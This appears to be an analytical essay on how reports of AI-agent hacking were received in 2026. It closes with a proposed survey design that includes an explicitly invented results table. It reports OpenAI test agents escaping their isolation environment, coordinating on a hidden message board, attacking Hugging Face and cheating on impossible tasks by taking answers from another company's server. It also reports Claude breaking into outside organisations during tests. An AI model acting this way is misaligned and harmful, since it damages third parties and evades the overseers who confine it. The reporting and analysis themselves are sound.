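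The report led to a congressional hearing but did not clearly change anyone's opinion. IAPP noted that the members discussed no concrete legislative proposals. Ogles suggested a bipartisan working group to develop some.

The hearing also included some evidence from outside Anthropic. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, granted that the campaign may not have used new methods, but cited the university experiment by Lin and colleagues as a sign that autonomous attacks were "no longer theoretical". This was probably the better argument for a listener who distrusted Anthropic's report, because the researchers had published their comparison with human professionals.

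### The reception of the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report drew a familiar complaint from a user on X, who wrote that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated it without asking meaningful questions. Combs quotes the post in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* without naming the user. One post cannot show what skeptics in general thought.

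The complaint that the report is unverifiable is justified for some cases but not others. In one case, somebody asked Claude for help with a grant application to study the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the institution named in the application, but did not identify it, so readers cannot judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. The Russian hacking campaign has the best outside support of any case in the report, because Microsoft had published indicators and its own account of the attacks six weeks earlier.

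Combs places Senator Bernie Sanders on the other side of the debate, but the post he quotes from Sanders warns that AI threatens the economy, privacy, democracy and children's well-being, and calls on Congress to stand up to technology companies. Sanders could make the same argument whether or not Anthropic described its cases accurately. Someone can fear AI companies and also distrust their reports, so support for regulation is a poor measure of belief in the reported intrusions.

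### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. No outside hacker directed them, so the incident shows what agents can do to a real company but not how criminals or spies misuse them.

The news also became public in a different order from news of the GTG-1002 campaign. According to The Blaze's *Automated cyberattacks are here* (2026), Hugging Face announced the breach in mid-July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the company at first had no idea where the attack came from. The company recorded 17,000 attacks from various internet addresses in a very short time, according to Dagens PS's *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*.

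OpenAI then gave researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to limited records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board, and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The researchers could not assess a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network because their data did not cover that period. Even so, the public had a victim's account and an outside review of the agents' behaviour, neither of which it had for GTG-1002.

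LeCun accepted that the attack had happened. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun also had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He blamed OpenAI's isolated environments, which he said were "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

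This is an important concession about what AI agents can do. If a badly designed test environment is all that keeps AI agents from breaking into a real company, the agents must be capable of it. The concession does not retract what LeCun said in November 2025, because it concerns a different incident, with newer models and better evidence. His general conclusion, that people exaggerate the danger from AI, stayed the same.

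Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, drew the opposite lesson from the attack. He thought the model in some sense knew that its makers had not intended it to attack, and that the model did not care. He and LeCun disagree about what counts as obeying, so further proof that the attack took place would not bring them closer together. According to CBS News, OpenAI had given some of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat, such as finding the answers on another company's server. As LeCun said, they were pursuing the goal they had been given, but they used means that nobody had asked for, which was what worried Soares.

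Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, called the incident clear evidence that the world does not know how to build such systems safely. He and Soares had worked on these dangers for years, so their alarm, like LeCun's calm, does not show that the reports changed anyone's mind.

Wolf's company depends on open models, so he had little reason to promote the fears that LeCun said threatened them. Yet he expected attacks of this kind to become among the most common, and said most companies had not realised how much had changed. It is unclear whether he had changed his mind, because his remarks came after July and do not show what he believed before then.

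Security experts mostly argued about blame. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside organisations during the company's own tests. Anthropic had discovered this by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in cybersecurity would see the failure as "sloppy". Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said nobody knew how widespread autonomous AI hacking was, since Anthropic had found these cases only once it started looking.

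Martin and Allen took Anthropic's word that the break-ins had happened, although the company had not named the victims and no outsider had yet confirmed its account. Outside confirmation therefore cannot fully explain why people accepted the 2026 incidents so readily. Anthropic was admitting to a mistake that could expose it to lawsuits, and people tend to believe admissions that hurt the speaker. The models had also improved since 2025, which made such break-ins easier to believe. Because the incidents differed in so many ways, nobody can tell how much the review by METR and Redwood Research contributed to that acceptance.

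### How to measure persuasion

Press quotations are a poor guide to what skeptics as a group believe, because journalists look for people with strong opinions and someone who changes their mind has little reason to announce it. A survey of the same security professionals before and after an incident would be more informative.

The survey should include a separate question for each reason for doubt. Participants could estimate the probability that an intrusion happened as described, that an AI agent did most of the work, that AI will increase the damage from hacking over the next year, and that the developer exaggerated for its own benefit. A single question about whether they found the report convincing would not distinguish Card's doubts from djnn's.

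Even then, simply comparing answers before and after would be misleading. Other events, such as the release of a new model, might change people's minds about AI hacking whether or not they had read the report. People selected for very low first answers will also tend to answer somewhat higher the second time, even if nothing has happened, because some of them were unusually doubtful on the first day.

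A control group solves both problems. A developer could show an unpublished threat report in confidence to a random third of the skeptics, and the same report with an outside investigator's findings to another third. The rest would see neither until the survey was over. Here is an invented result for 300 skeptics who all began by thinking it unlikely that an agent could do most of the work of an intrusion:

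| What they read | Skeptics in the group | Now think it likely | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 30 | – |
| The developer's report | 100 | 36 | 6 points |
| The report and an outside review | 100 | 50 | 20 points |

Compared with the control group, the developer's report increased the share of skeptics who changed their minds by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so it may have had no effect. Without that comparison, the report would seem to have persuaded 36 percent of the skeptics who read it. The 20-point difference for the report with the outside review is unlikely to be due to chance. To detect a true effect of 6 points reliably, researchers would need nearly 1,000 skeptics in each group, which would be hard to find in a specialised profession.

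The researchers should also ask participants for forecasts that can be checked later, such as how many intrusions security firms will publicly attribute to AI agents in the next year. Participants may say a report convinced them because they think the researchers want to hear that. If their forecasts stay the same, the report probably didn't change what they expect to happen.
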